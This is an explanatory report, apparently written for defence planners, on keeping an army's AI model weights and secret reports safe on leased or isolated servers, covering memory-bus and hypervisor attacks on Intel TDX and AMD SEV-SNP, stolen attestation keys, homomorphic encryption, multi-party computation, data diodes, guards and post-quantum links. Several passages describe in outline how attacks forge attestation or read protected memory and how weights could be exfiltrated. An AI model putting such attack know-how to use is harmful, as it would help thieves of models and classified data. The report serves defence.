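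BadRAM, an attack from late 2024, made a memory module report a false size, so that two addresses pointed to the same memory location and an attacker could reach protected data through the unguarded one. It needed $10 of equipment to break AMD's protections, according to SecurityWeek. Intel and AMD responded with software fixes. The same research group then got around these fixes with Battering RAM, an interposer that redirects addresses while the server is running. KU Leuven, the university that led the work, says the interposer costs less than 50 euros. WireTap, the forerunner of TEE.fail, reads memory without changing it. It extracted an SGX attestation key within 45 minutes, according to SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion*.

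| Attack | Disclosed | Memory | Equipment cost | Reads or alters | Remedy for existing machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadRAM | Late 2024 | DDR4, DDR5 | About $10 | Both | Software fixes |
| Battering RAM | Autumn 2025 | DDR4 | Under €50 | Both | None for the attacked Intel processors; newer ones have an integrity mode |
| WireTap | Autumn 2025 | DDR4 | Under $1,000 | Reads | None |
| TEE.fail | October 2025 | DDR5 | Under $1,000 | Reads | None |
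| DDRop | September 2026 | DDR5 | $159 | Both | Intel's integrity mode blocks part of it |

DDRop is probably the most worrying attack in this table for an army with new servers. De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) built an interposer that makes selected writes to memory disappear. The old data stay in place and still decrypt correctly, so the processor treats them as current. *DDRop* compares encrypted memory to a locked notebook without dates or page numbers. The memory lacks freshness, a guarantee that the data are the latest version.

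On TDX, a dropped write can leave the attacker's own data in a page table, which tells the processor where each part of a virtual machine's memory is. The researchers used this to switch a victim's virtual machine into debug mode, which lets the host read everything. Each attempt had a 50% chance of working, so at least one of five independent attempts would work about 97% of the time. They then copied the memory in plaintext and restored the original setting. The victim kept running, and its attestation status did not change. They could also start a virtual machine with a backdoor and overwrite its measurement with that of an approved one, and TDX would sign the false report. SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* reports that the effects on AMD are more limited.

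Earlier DDR5 interposers had to slow the memory down, which a careful operator might notice. DDRop runs at full speed. An attacker can install it in minutes on a single visit and then work entirely through software.

All the equipment in the table fits within the $1,000 budget of hobbyists, RAND's lowest tier of attacker. The prices leave out months of expert work, but the DDRop designs are public, so the next attacker can skip much of that work. Cost no longer keeps anyone out, but an attacker must still get physical access to the server and take over its host software.

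### Attacks through software alone

Some attacks don't require anyone to visit the data centre. The attacker must already control the hypervisor, and sometimes also the BIOS, the firmware that starts the server. A dishonest cloud company controls both, and a hacker who took over its control plane might too.

CacheWarp, from 2023, was the first such attack to defeat SEV-SNP's integrity protection, according to Unmitigated Risk. It made the processor discard recent changes before they reached memory, so that a program carried on with old values. DDRop later produced much the same effect with hardware. In January 2026, researchers at the CISPA Helmholtz Center in Germany disclosed StackWarp, which affects five generations of AMD processors, Zen 1 to Zen 5. The host manipulates the stack pointer, which marks where a program keeps its temporary data and the address it should return to. The Hacker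 News (2026), a security news site, reports that the host can then run its own code inside the confidential virtual machine. Theobald (2026), writing for CISPA in *StackWarp*, points out that the host doesn't have to read the encrypted memory first. On the leased server, that code could change the model's answers.

In February 2025, Google disclosed a flaw in how AMD's processors check updates to their microcode, the built-in instructions that determine how a processor carries out a program's commands. The flaw is listed as CVE-2024-56161 in the public catalogue of security flaws. Manufacturers update microcode to fix errors, and AMD's processors are supposed to accept only updates that AMD has signed, but they checked the signature with an insecure hash. According to Aviatrix, a network security company, someone with administrator rights could load malicious microcode on several generations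 of AMD's EPYC server processors. The processor, which is meant to keep the hypervisor out, would then follow the attacker's instructions. AMD has issued updates.

Fabricked, an attack disclosed in April 2026 by researchers at ETH Zurich, exploits another weak point in how AMD's servers start. During start-up, a separate security processor sets up the table SEV-SNP uses to track who owns each page of memory. A malicious host can misdirect traffic on the chip's internal network so that SEV-SNP's protection never fully takes effect. The host can then read and change protected memory and forge attestation reports. According to Tom's Hardware, the attack works every time.

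AMD fixed this, but in November a team from ETH Zurich published a new attack on the same network. *Mior* (2026) describes how the host diverts the security processor's reads and writes to a device that the attacker controls, so the start-up checks pass even though the table is not in place. The earlier fix evidently left other routes open, so an army shouldn't assume that the fix for Mior will be the last.

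Skyfall, which became public in the same week, exploits the processor's cache, a small, fast store for recently used data. To save time, AMD's processors predict where in the cache an item is from a short hash of its address. *SKYFALL* shows that an attacker can choose an address with the same hash as a protected one and read data that a confidential virtual machine left in the cache. The attack cannot change data, but it could expose the key to the weights.

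Intel's TDX has had serious flaws too. *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with support for Live Migration* (Swidowski, Moghimi and colleagues, 2026) describes a review that Google carried out with Intel in 2025. The review found five vulnerabilities and 35 lesser problems, according to SecurityWeek. The worst vulnerability was in live migration, which moves a running virtual machine to another server. A malicious host could change the machine's status from "migratable" to "debuggable" during the move and read all of its memory. This could happen after the machine had passed attestation, according to CRN's *Intel: Google Helped Us Find Vulnerabilities*, so an army's check at start-up would not have detected the attack. A joint review by Intel and Microsoft, which also covered migration, found six vulnerabilities, three of which broke TDX's basic guarantee of confidentiality and integrity. An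 army that doesn't need migration would be safer refusing virtual machines that allow it.

A host can also learn about the data without breaking the encryption. A set of tools called TDXRay traces which parts of memory a TDX machine uses, down to a single cache line (64 bytes). If a program looks up each word of a question in a table, the pattern of lookups could reveal some of the words. In *TDXRay*, its reply to the researchers, AMD says such side channels are known and outside the scope of its own protection, and advises programmers to write constant-time code.

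### Who installs the patches?

The makers have fixed most of the software flaws, though not always quickly.

| Disclosed in 2026 | Affects | What the host could do | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| StackWarp (January) | AMD SEV-SNP | Run its own code inside the virtual machine | AMD updates, most of them from 2025 |
| Migration flaw, CVE-2025-30513 (February) | Intel TDX | Read the whole virtual machine | Intel firmware, February |
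| Fabricked (April) | AMD SEV-SNP | Read and alter memory, forge attestation | AMD updates, April |
| Mior (November) | AMD SEV-SNP | Read and alter memory, forge attestation | Security firmware in August; platform firmware planned for December |
| Skyfall (November) | AMD SEV-SNP | Read leftover data | Microcode in August; platform firmware planned for November |

The dates for Mior and Skyfall come from The Hacker News' *Confidential Computing*, a running collection of reports. AMD gives platform firmware to server makers, who must build it into BIOS updates for their own models before operators can install it. Mior's code is already public, so some servers will probably stay exposed for weeks or months while anyone can read how the attack works. Intel patched more TDX flaws in August 2026, in an advisory it rated high severity (Intel, 2026).

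On a leased server, the operator installs these updates. When Fabricked became public, Google Cloud's *Security bulletins* told customers that Google had already applied the fix and that they needed to do nothing. The army therefore relies on the operator to fix a flaw that only the operator, or someone who has taken over its systems, can exploit. But as Sakurai notes, the attestation keys change with every security update, so the army's key broker can refuse a server that still signs with an old key.

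Google rated Fabricked as medium severity, although it gives an attacker full access to protected memory. Severity ratings are usually lower when an attack requires high privileges, which makes sense for a company that trusts its administrators. An army that bought confidential computing because it does not trust the operator should treat such flaws as critical.

### What can one stolen attestation key do?

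The key that TEE.fail extracts belongs to a single processor, but an attacker can use it to sign a report about a machine that doesn't exist. A foreign intelligence service could buy a used Xeon server and extract the key in its own laboratory, without going near the army's data centre.

The service would still have to get the army to connect to the wrong machine, for instance by bribing a cloud administrator to start the army's encrypted file on a different server. That server would present the forged report, the key broker would release the weight key, and the service would have the model. An inspection of the army's real servers would find nothing, because the attack wouldn't touch them. One leaked key therefore weakens the evidence from every other machine of the same type, because the verifier can confirm only that some genuine Intel key signed the report, not that the key is still inside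 the processor.

Intel can revoke a leaked key once it knows of the leak, but it may never learn of the leak if the thief uses the key sparingly. Sakurai writes that even after a discovery, someone has to report the machine to the maker, and the maker may take time to act. A security update replaces the keys but doesn't change the memory encryption, so an attacker who still has the server can extract the new key too. Van Schaik, Seto and colleagues studied earlier failures of SGX and advised developers to assume that it would break again. They also asked for faster, automatic updates, but an air-gapped site can't receive them.

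A list of approved processors gives better protection, because Intel's certificate ties each key to the identification number of its chip, so a key from the laboratory's server can't pass as one from the army's. Chuang and colleagues recommend such lists. Sakurai built a version in which an organisation signs a certificate for each of its own chips, and the extra check took about 5 milliseconds. Intel offers a similar system for its processors, and AMD lets cloud companies sign reports with a key that shows which company runs the server.

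The army knows which servers it leases, so it should easily be able to record their chip numbers at the start and reject all others, even without a connection to Intel. It can also remove a suspicious server from the list immediately. But the list doesn't help if an attacker gains physical access to an approved server. Sakurai excludes that case and leaves physical security to the organisation that runs the machines.

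### Are physical attacks out of scope?

Intel and AMD both say that all the interposer attacks fall outside the protection their products offer. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that AMD plans no mitigations for TEE.fail because SEV-SNP does not cover physical attacks. In response to WireTap and Battering RAM, Intel declined to issue CVE numbers and cited a 2021 paper in which it had already described these limits. It added that customers should understand how well the platforms they trust are physically protected.

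The makers did document the exclusion, so the reply is fair to that extent, but some of Intel's own engineers have been more optimistic. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel® TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (Patidar, Bindra and colleagues, 2026), by a team from Manifold Labs and Intel, presents a network that runs customers' AI workloads on servers with anonymous owners and aims to protect model weights from those owners. Each machine has to attest again about every 72 minutes and from the same internet address, but an owner with an interposer could satisfy both conditions. The paper appeared nine months after TEE.fail and relies on TDX in the situation that Intel's security announcements exclude.

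At a guarded site that the army runs itself, the makers' reply is reasonably sound, because an attacker needs both control of the host's software and a way past the guards. Confidential computing is still useful there because it protects the model from a hacker who has taken over the hypervisor but can't enter the building. The main weaknesses are insiders and deliveries. De Meulemeester and colleagues list rogue technicians and contractors as possible attackers, along with anyone who can plant an interposer or swap a memory module during shipping. A device planted in transit gets past the guards because it is inside the server. The army can reduce these risks by opening new servers to check the memory sockets, sending technicians in pairs, and using enclosures that react to tampering.

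At a leased site, the reply leaves the army without much of the protection it paid for. The army bought confidential computing to keep the cloud company out, but that company owns the building, employs the technicians and controls the hypervisor, so it has everything that TEE.fail and DDRop require. The company's guards protect the server from strangers, but for protection from the company's own staff, the army can rely only on their honesty and the company's internal controls.

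A government can also force a cloud company to give it access, which De Meulemeester and colleagues list as one way to install an interposer. The danger is small for an army that leases from a company in its own country, but an army that leases from a foreign company may most want to keep out the state that could issue such an order. That army could ask for a locked cage that only its own soldiers can unlock, although the site would then resemble one that it guards itself.

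### What would better memory encryption cost?

The original SGX for personal computers resisted these attacks because it encrypted the same data differently on every write. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel dropped this feature on servers to increase encrypted memory from 512 megabytes to a terabyte.

Detecting when an attacker has changed memory or restored old data would take up memory on a large server and slow it down. Suppose the processor stores an 8-byte counter and an 8-byte authentication tag for every 64 bytes of data. The counter goes up with every write and makes each ciphertext different, and the tag reveals changes. For one terabyte of data, the counters and tags would take up roughly another 250 gigabytes. An attacker could still restore old data together with its old counter and tag, so the processor must protect the counters with further counters, in a tree whose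 top stays inside the chip. If each counter covers eight below it, the tree needs eight levels for 512 megabytes of data and twelve for a terabyte. A single write may change a counter at every level, although caching avoids some of this work.

Intel's cryptographic integrity mode, available on fifth-generation Xeon and on Xeon 6 processors with performance cores, is a partial remedy with less overhead because it adds tags without the tree. Intel recommends it against attacks like Battering RAM. It also stops DDRop from tampering with another customer's virtual machine, and the army should insist on it for that reason. But an old tag still matches old data, so the mode can't guarantee freshness. De Meulemeester and colleagues could still forge the measurement of a virtual machine they had started themselves. The tags also don't stop TEE.fail, because it doesn't change any data.

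Another proposal, *SecDDR* (2022), protects the link between processor and memory instead. Each memory module has its own secret key and certificate, which the processor checks at start-up before setting up an authenticated connection. This avoids the large tree, but it needs new memory modules and adds their manufacturer to the trusted computing base. An observer could still see the flow of reads and writes, which can be enough to learn secrets. *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus*, by Lee, Jung and colleagues, showed this with an earlier attack that used only the addresses.

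None of these stronger designs can be added to existing servers through an update. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that microcode cannot change the memory encryption engine, and as of 2026 Sakurai considers it unrealistic to wait for a robust hardware fix.

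## Can a model run on data that stays encrypted throughout?

A trusted execution environment has to decrypt data before computing on it, so anyone who breaks in can read the data. Homomorphic encryption lets a server compute without decrypting. The army encrypts a report, the leased server computes on the ciphertext, and only the army can decrypt the answer. Someone who attaches an interposer to the server's memory sees only ciphertext. This already works for a small language model, although slowly.

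### Adding two encrypted numbers

A toy version needs only school arithmetic. Suppose two bases have 3 and 4 broken-down tanks, and the army wants a cloud server to add the figures without learning them. The army's secret key is the number 100,003. To encrypt a figure, the army adds a random multiple of 100, called the noise, and then a random multiple of the key:

- 3 + 200 + 5 × 100,003 = 500,218
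- 4 + 100 + 8 × 100,003 = 800,128

The server adds the two ciphertexts and returns 1,300,346. The army divides this by its key, which leaves a remainder of 307. The last two digits, 07, are the answer, 7, and the other 300 is the sum of the two noises.

The noise protects the key. Without it, someone who guessed both figures could subtract them from the ciphertexts, which would leave 5 × 100,003 and 8 × 100,003. The largest common factor of those two numbers is the key. (Numbers this small are easy to break anyway, and real schemes use far larger ones.)

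### Why multiplication causes trouble

The server can also multiply the two ciphertexts. When the army divides the result by the key, the remainder is 203 × 104 = 21,112, and the last two digits give the correct product, 12. But the noise has grown from a few hundred to about 21,000. If the server multiplies by the first ciphertext again, the message and its noise add up to 4,285,736, which is larger than the key. The remainder is now 85,610, so the army reads 10 instead of 36.

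The server therefore has to reset the noise during a long calculation. Cryptographers looked for a way to do this for thirty years before Craig Gentry found one, according to The Stack's *Is fully homomorphic encryption, cryptography's holy grail, inching closer to mainstream use*. In his method, called bootstrapping, the army gives the server an encrypted copy of the key. The server uses it to run the decryption procedure under encryption, which produces a new ciphertext of the same number with little noise, without revealing the number to the server.

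Encrypted language models mostly use the CKKS scheme, which works with approximate numbers. *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) explains that a CKKS ciphertext starts with a limited number of levels and that multiplications use them up. Bootstrapping restores the levels, but it is slow and adds a small error.

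### Why neural networks are slow under encryption

The ciphertexts are very large. *Cachemir* (2026), which presents a system for encrypted language models, packs 32,768 numbers into one ciphertext. The ciphertext consists of two polynomials, each with 65,536 coefficients of up to 1,763 bits, and takes up as much as 29 MB. The unencrypted numbers would fit into about 66 KB.

CKKS is also limited to adding, multiplying and shifting numbers around, while a language model needs exponentials, divisions and square roots. Programmers replace these with polynomials that are accurate only within a chosen range. A wider range needs a longer polynomial, which uses up more levels and so needs more bootstrapping. Language models need a wide range because a few of their internal values are far larger than the rest.

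Fan and colleagues start from weights that others have transformed to spread out these large values, and they set the ranges using sample texts. Two collections of ordinary text gave similar ranges overall, but later inputs could still fall outside them, so the researchers add safety margins and checks. Military reports full of grid references and abbreviations might produce different ranges, so the army should calibrate such a system on its own texts.

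### How fast is it in 2026?

In 2025, an encrypted run of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters took 295 seconds to process 128 tokens on eight H100 GPUs. Fan and colleagues needed 366 seconds for the same task on a single H100.

On 30 November 2026, the Belgian company Belfort opened a public preview of Bel-0, a version of Llama 3.1 that runs entirely on encrypted data. De Poorter (2026) reports in *Bel-0 never sees your prompt. It still knows the answer* that it is more than 20 times faster than the best academic prototypes. Faisal (2026) reports in *Bel-0 Runs an AI Chatbot on Data It Never Decrypts* that it is about 70 times slower than the same model without encryption, which implies that the unencrypted model runs at about 120 tokens per second.

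| System | Model | Hardware | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older method (THOR), rerun by Fan and colleagues | Llama 3, 8 billion | One H100 | 1,652 seconds for a 128-token input |
| Fan and colleagues | Llama 3, 8 billion | One H100 | 366 seconds for a 128-token input |
| Bel-0 | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | Eight B200s | 4.8 seconds to the first token, then 1.7 tokens per second |
| No encryption | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | Not stated | About 120 tokens per second |

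The difference in throughput is more than 70-fold, because an ordinary server answers many users at once and Bel-0 answers one. Confidential computing, by comparison, rarely reduces throughput by more than half. The encryption hardly affects the answers, though. Faisal reports that in a test with 304,061 tokens, Bel-0 chose a different token from the unencrypted model about 85 times (0.028%).

At these speeds, a 100-token answer takes about a minute, and the eight GPUs could produce roughly 570 such answers in a ten-hour night. If the army only wanted to sort messages into categories, with one token per answer, the GPUs could process about 7,500 messages in the same time. The messages would have to be short, because Belfort's *Current limitations* gives a maximum of 128 tokens for the prompt, or perhaps 100 words, and 513 for the prompt and answer together. The model is also much smaller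 than the 70-billion-parameter one on the leased server. Belfort is aiming for 27 and later 70 billion parameters in its next two generations.

### Chips built for encrypted computing

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, has paid for faster hardware through its Data Protection in Virtual Environments (DPRIVE) programme. Intel joined in 2021 (IAPP, *Intel joins DARPA in working toward homomorphic encryption*, 2021). According to Intel's press release, carried by TechPowerUp, engineers would first develop and verify the basic circuits, then combine them into a chip with its own software. Microsoft joined as the cloud partner.

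Intel demonstrated the resulting chip, Heracles, in February 2026. Slashdot's *Intel Demos Chip To Compute With Encrypted Data* quotes an IEEE Spectrum report that current processors and GPUs can take thousands to tens of thousands of times longer to compute on encrypted data than on decrypted data. Tom's Hardware's *Intel's Heracles chip computes fully encrypted data without decrypting it* reports that, by Intel's own measurements, Heracles performs seven basic operations between 1,074 and 5,547 times as fast as a 24-core Xeon processor.

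In Intel's demonstration, a voter checked that an encrypted database had recorded her ballot correctly. The check took 15 milliseconds on a Xeon processor and 14 microseconds on Intel's Heracles chip. Checking 100 million ballots would take more than 17 days on the Xeon and 23 minutes on Heracles, according to Root.cz's Czech report *Intel předvedl čip pro výpočty se šifrovanými daty*.

The gain for language models will probably be much smaller, because Intel compared Heracles with a general-purpose processor, while the fastest encrypted language models already run on GPUs. Intel also tested seven basic operations rather than a whole model. Heracles was still a prototype when Techstrong.it reported on it. Niobium (2026), an American company, is preparing another accelerator for production at Samsung.

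If an accelerator chip handles only encrypted data, an army could use it without trusting the manufacturer to keep secrets. A backdoor in the chip would reveal only ciphertext, although it could still corrupt the results.

### What the server cannot learn

According to Kun (2026), in *Updates on HEIR, the homomorphic encryption compiler project*, homomorphic encryption hides a program's inputs, outputs and intermediate values from the computer running it, as long as nobody breaks the cryptography. Kun works on HEIR, Google's tool for converting ordinary programs into encrypted ones, which can already handle some small AI models. For the secrecy of the reports, the server's processor, its hypervisor and the cloud company's staff are all outside the trusted computing base. No trusted execution environment excludes all three, and homomorphic encryption also has no attestation key to steal.

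The guarantee depends on an assumption, called ring learning with errors, that nobody can efficiently solve certain equations between polynomials when each equation contains a small random error. A state-level attacker could copy the army's ciphertexts today and store them in case the assumption fails, which is a concern for reports that must stay secret for decades.

The guarantee doesn't necessarily cover the weights. In Fan and colleagues' system, the server holds them unencrypted. That is harmless with a published model like Llama, but an army that uploaded its own secret model would be giving it to the cloud company. The army could encrypt the weights as well, but the server would then have to multiply ciphertexts by ciphertexts in every layer, which is slower still.

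*SLIP-SEC* (Jain, Lokam and colleagues, 2025) instead protects weights by splitting the model's calculations between a computer that the owner trusts and one that the owner doesn't, using random masks to hide what passes between them. The paper proves that an untrusted computer that follows the protocol can't learn the protected weights, even with unlimited computing power, and adds random checks to catch one that cheats. The army would still need a trusted computer of its own.

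### What encryption leaves open

The server can return a wrong answer. Anyone can compute on a homomorphic ciphertext without the key, so anyone can also change it. In the tank example, an intruder who adds 1 to 500,218 changes the number of broken-down tanks from 3 to 4 without knowing either number. Belfort acknowledges that its server could run a different model and return the result as a valid ciphertext. A foreign intelligence service that hijacked the server could therefore corrupt the assessments, even though it couldn't read the army's reports.

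As with confidential computing, the operator can still switch the server off and see when it is busy. The operator also sees each request's network address and size.

An attacker who can't read anything on the server will mainly target the key, which is on the analyst's laptop along with the unencrypted question. In Bel-0's preview, all users share one secret key, so anyone who obtains a ciphertext can decrypt it, and Belfort tells people to enter only test data. Belfort plans to give users their own keys, but each one requires about 45 GB of additional key material on the server, or about 45 terabytes for 1,000 analysts. The army could save space by giving a whole unit one key, but then a single stolen laptop would expose the entire unit's reports.

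Homomorphic encryption, like confidential computing, hides misuse from the cloud company. The army therefore has to record its analysts' questions itself, on their devices, before encrypting them.

### Can the server prove that it ran the right model?

A zero-knowledge proof would let the server show that it ran the agreed model on the agreed input without revealing secrets such as the weights. The server expresses the computation as a very large set of equations and produces a short proof that they all hold. Checking the proof typically takes far less work than repeating the computation (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026, *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*). Producing it takes thousands of times as much computation as ordinary inference, according to a figure based on a 2024 system (Pal, Zahran and colleagues, 2026, *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs*). At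 2,000 times, an answer that takes one second would need 33 minutes of proving. The proof would show only that the server did the calculation correctly, and the model itself could still be wrong.

Pal and colleagues propose a check that needs less computation. The user hides three test tokens at random places in the prompt, knowing what the right model would output for them. Because the prompt is encrypted, the server can't tell which tokens are tests, so if it swaps the model, it gets them wrong. Even a single step of further training changed the test outputs by at least 471 on the paper's scale, while runs of the unchanged model differed by at most about 11.

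The check is much weaker against a server that cheats on only part of the prompt. If the server skips one of 103 tokens, three of which are tests, it escapes detection 97% of the time. The check would give the army a reasonable defence against a swapped model, but it wouldn't guarantee every word of an assessment.

### Sharing a secret between several parties

Secure multi-party computation protects data by dividing them among several computers, so that no single one can read them. Suppose allies A, B and C have 120, 340 and 210 air-defence missiles and want to know their total without revealing their individual stocks. Each ally splits its number into three random-looking shares that add up to it when only the last three digits of the sum are counted. It keeps one share and sends one to each partner.

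| | Share for A | Share for B | Share for C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's 120 | 415 | 902 | 803 |
| B's 340 | 77 | 518 | 745 |
| C's 210 | 631 | 264 | 315 |
| Sum, last three digits | 123 | 684 | 863 |

Each ally adds up the shares it holds and announces the sum. The three sums add up to 1,670, so the allies have 670 missiles between them. B sees only 902 from A, which could belong to a stock of any size.

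If B and C collude, they can subtract their own stocks from 670 and find A's 120. No cryptography can prevent this, because they need only the agreed result and their own figures. With more allies, the total would reveal less to any two of them.

Collusion does more damage when the army leaves all the shares with outside companies. If it divides a secret report between two cloud companies, they can combine the shares and read it, and the army might never notice. A state-level attacker could do the same by hacking both companies, or by ordering them to cooperate if they are in its territory. The army can prevent this by keeping one share on its own computer, which then has to take part in every calculation.

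Multi-party computation can also run language models, and some systems hide both the user's question and the provider's weights. Additions are easy, as the table shows, but multiplications require the computers to exchange messages. Fan and colleagues list this communication among the main sources of overhead in such systems. It might be tolerable between two data centres with a fast connection, but probably not over a field radio.

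### Which military tasks fit today?

Encrypted computation is best suited to small, well-defined calculations between parties that don't fully trust each other. Allies could add up their ammunition stocks or count the ships that appear on both of their watch lists without sharing the underlying data. Ordinary computers could do this because such calculations need few multiplications.

Encrypted computation also suits private database queries. An intelligence service could ask whether an ally's database contains a certain phone number without revealing the number. The database has to process every record for each query, because skipping a record would reveal that the query did not concern it. Chips like Heracles should help most with this kind of work.

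A published model can sort short messages overnight on Bel-0's technology, once each user has a separate key. Live analysis of long reports with a 70-billion-parameter model is not yet possible. De Poorter says Belfort works with NATO, among other organisations, but does not say what the work involves.

Private queries can also hide misuse. The ally that owns the database can't see whom its partner looks up, so it would not notice if one of the partner's analysts searched for a journalist or a former spouse. The two services would have to agree on limits beforehand, such as a maximum number of queries per day, and the partner would have to keep records that someone can inspect.

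## What can air gaps, one-way links and network encryption guarantee?

Armed forces mostly run their AI models on unencrypted data and rely on isolation to keep attackers out. An air gap gives a remote hacker nothing to connect to, but it doesn't stop people who are already inside or control what they carry in and out.

In November 2025, Google Cloud (2025) announced a multi-million-dollar contract to supply an air-gapped system of this kind to NATO's Joint Analysis, Training and Education Centre. According to Breaking Defense (2025), the data stay on NATO territory, under the control of NATO's communications agency. Sambi (2026), a Google vice-president, describes the product as fully disconnected and running on hardware that Google supplies. A hacker who breaks into Google therefore can't reach NATO's data over the internet. But Google makes the hardware and software, and someone has to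 carry its updates in, so the company remains in the trusted computing base.

### One-way links

An isolated site still needs new reports and software updates, and it may have to send results out. A data diode physically lets data pass in only one direction. It typically has a light source at one end of an optical fibre and a light detector at the other. The receiving end has no light source, so even an attacker who controls all its software can't send anything back. The receiver also can't tell the sender whether a file arrived intact, so the sender has to transmit it more than once or add error-correcting data.

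The direction of the diode determines what it protects:

| Direction | What it prevents | What can still cross |
|---|---|---|
| Into the secret network | Secrets leaving over this link | Malicious files, false reports, poisoned updates |
| Out of the secret network | Outsiders sending in commands or malware over this link | Any secret that someone inside puts on the link |

An inward diode suits the army's server, which has to receive reports and keep them secret. An outward diode would suit a radar station that shares what it detects, because nobody could tamper with the radar through the link. A site that installs one diode in each direction has a two-way connection, so an attacker can send instructions through one and collect secrets from the other.

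In *Broadcast Zero-Trust Edge Computing*, Srinivasan and Vasu (2026) design an AI terminal with no network interface, which receives data only through a diode or a broadcast receiver that cannot transmit. They prove that a remote attacker cannot reach it, but the proof relies heavily on defining a malicious broadcast as a supply-chain attack, not a remote one. The threats they list from such broadcasts include data that crash the decoder, compressed files that expand until they fill the memory, and tampered model weights hidden in an update.

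The terminal therefore checks a digital signature before it processes anything. This stops attackers who can't produce a valid signature, but not one who has stolen the signing key or broken into the sender's computers. The design also permits a weaker version, in which software blocks outgoing traffic on an ordinary internet connection. An attacker who found a flaw in that software could turn outgoing traffic back on.

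### Guards between classification levels

A guard is a computer that inspects each message before passing it between networks of different classification levels. It looks for malware in messages going up to the more secret network and for secrets in messages going down.

Guards work best on messages with a fixed format. Suppose the army uses its secret network to tell an unclassified supply depot when to deliver fuel. The guard could allow only a unit number, a place and a time, and reject everything else. Even then, malware on the secret side could hide information in the choice of minute. Choosing one of 60 minutes conveys almost 6 bits, so 44 messages could leak a 256-bit encryption key. If the guard rounds every time to the nearest quarter of an hour, each message conveys only 2 bits, and leaking the key takes 128 messages.

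An AI model's answers are much harder to check because they are free text. A guard can search for classification labels and forbidden words, but it can't reliably detect whether a harmless-looking summary reveals a secret. The army could label each answer with the highest classification of any document the model used, which is safe but would leave most answers too highly classified to send to a less classified network. A human could review the answers instead, but that is slow and the reviewer will sometimes miss things.

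Secrets can also reach the wrong person without crossing a guard. Many military AI systems search a store of documents and give the model those that seem relevant to a question. In *How the Air Force Is Making AI Safe for the Battlefield* (Collins, 2026), Ron Wilcom of the contractor Clarity Business Solutions warns that such a search can fetch a document the analyst is not cleared to read, and he recommends filtering the search by each user's clearance. The US Air Force is pursuing multi-level security, in which data of several classification levels share one system and each user sees only the permitted part. On such a system, a mistake in the filter would expose secrets that separate networks would have kept apart.

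### Encryption between sites

When reports travel between two sites over a leased cable or a satellite, an encryptor at each end protects them. US forces use devices that the National Security Agency (NSA) has certified for classified traffic, or two layers of commercial encryption, one inside the other and normally from different suppliers. If an attacker has a 1-in-20 chance of knowing a usable flaw in each product, and the flaws are independent, the chance that the attacker can break both is 1 in 400. But two products that use the same programming library may both contain its mistakes, so their flaws may not be independent.

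When an encrypted link joins two isolated sites, someone who taps the cable gets only ciphertext and can't alter messages unnoticed. They can still see the amount and timing of traffic unless the encryptors send at a constant rate. The link doesn't isolate the sites from each other, so an intruder at one can send malware to the other through the encryptors, which handle it like any other traffic.

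An eavesdropper can also store the ciphertext and try to decrypt it later. The two ends normally use public-key cryptography to agree on a secret key, then encrypt the traffic with AES-256. A large quantum computer could break the older public-key methods, although probably not AES-256. The NSA warns that adversaries are already collecting encrypted communications (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption*). If a foreign service recorded the army's model weights in transit today and decrypted them in 2036, the model would be obsolete. But if the army had trained it on secret reports, the model might still reveal the names of informants.

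Stern (2026) reports that the United States has approved ML-KEM-1024 as the replacement for establishing keys and ML-DSA-87 for signing messages in commercial equipment in its national security systems. AES-256 remains in use. New equipment must support quantum-resistant algorithms from January 2027. According to ExecutiveGov's *NSA to Develop PQC Resources for National Security Systems*, older systems that can't run these algorithms are due to be removed by 2030, and the War Department wants to convert its whole force by 2031.

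The new algorithms have had a setback too. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published a theoretical quantum attack, found by an internal Claude model, on the mathematics behind both ML-KEM and ML-DSA. MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration* reports that a panel of 21 independent cryptographers concluded that the attack falls far short of breaking either one. At the key sizes in use, it needs far more computing power than the best earlier attacks, which are already impractical. Two days later the NSA told operators to speed up the move to the new algorithms anyway. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that Anthropic is "somewhat less confident" in the mathematics over the long run.

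The panel also advises combining schemes built on different mathematics, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption*. In the two-layer approach, using two suppliers protects the army against a programming error in one product, but if both products use ML-KEM, a real break of ML-KEM would open both layers. Secret keys that couriers deliver to both ends in advance would avoid this problem because they don't depend on public-key mathematics. They are laborious to distribute, though, and the Pentagon excluded them when it asked industry in August for interim software encryption, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Seeks Software-Only Encryption Solutions for Post-Quantum Transition*.

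The most urgent purchases are probably devices with a root of trust fixed in the chip. The NSA gives priority to these and to firmware signatures because they may be impossible to update later, according to MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems*. For firmware, Stern also lists the signature methods LMS and XMSS, which rely on hash functions and so would not be affected by a break of ML-DSA.

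### How long would it take to steal the model?

If an attacker gets into the army's server, a limit on outgoing traffic can still protect the weights. The 70 GB file contains 560 billion bits, which would take 56 seconds to send at 10 gigabits per second but about three and a half years at 5 kilobits per second. By then the army would probably have replaced the model. A separate device has to enforce the limit, because an attacker who controls the server could remove a limit set there.

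The limit can't be lower than the traffic the analysts need. Suppose the server produces 1,000 tokens per second for all its users, at about four bytes per token, or 32 kilobits per second. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) notes that services which stream their answers wrap every token in about 200 bytes of formatting. This raises the traffic to 1.6 megabits per second, enough for a thief to send out the weights in four days. Without the formatting, the army could set a limit at which the theft would take more than six months.

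Other secrets are much smaller. At 5 kilobits per second, an attacker could send:

- a 256-bit encryption key in a twentieth of a second
- a 200-word summary in about 2 seconds
- a list of 500 targets, with 40 bytes for each, in 32 seconds
- about 5,400 intelligence reports of 10 kilobytes each in a day

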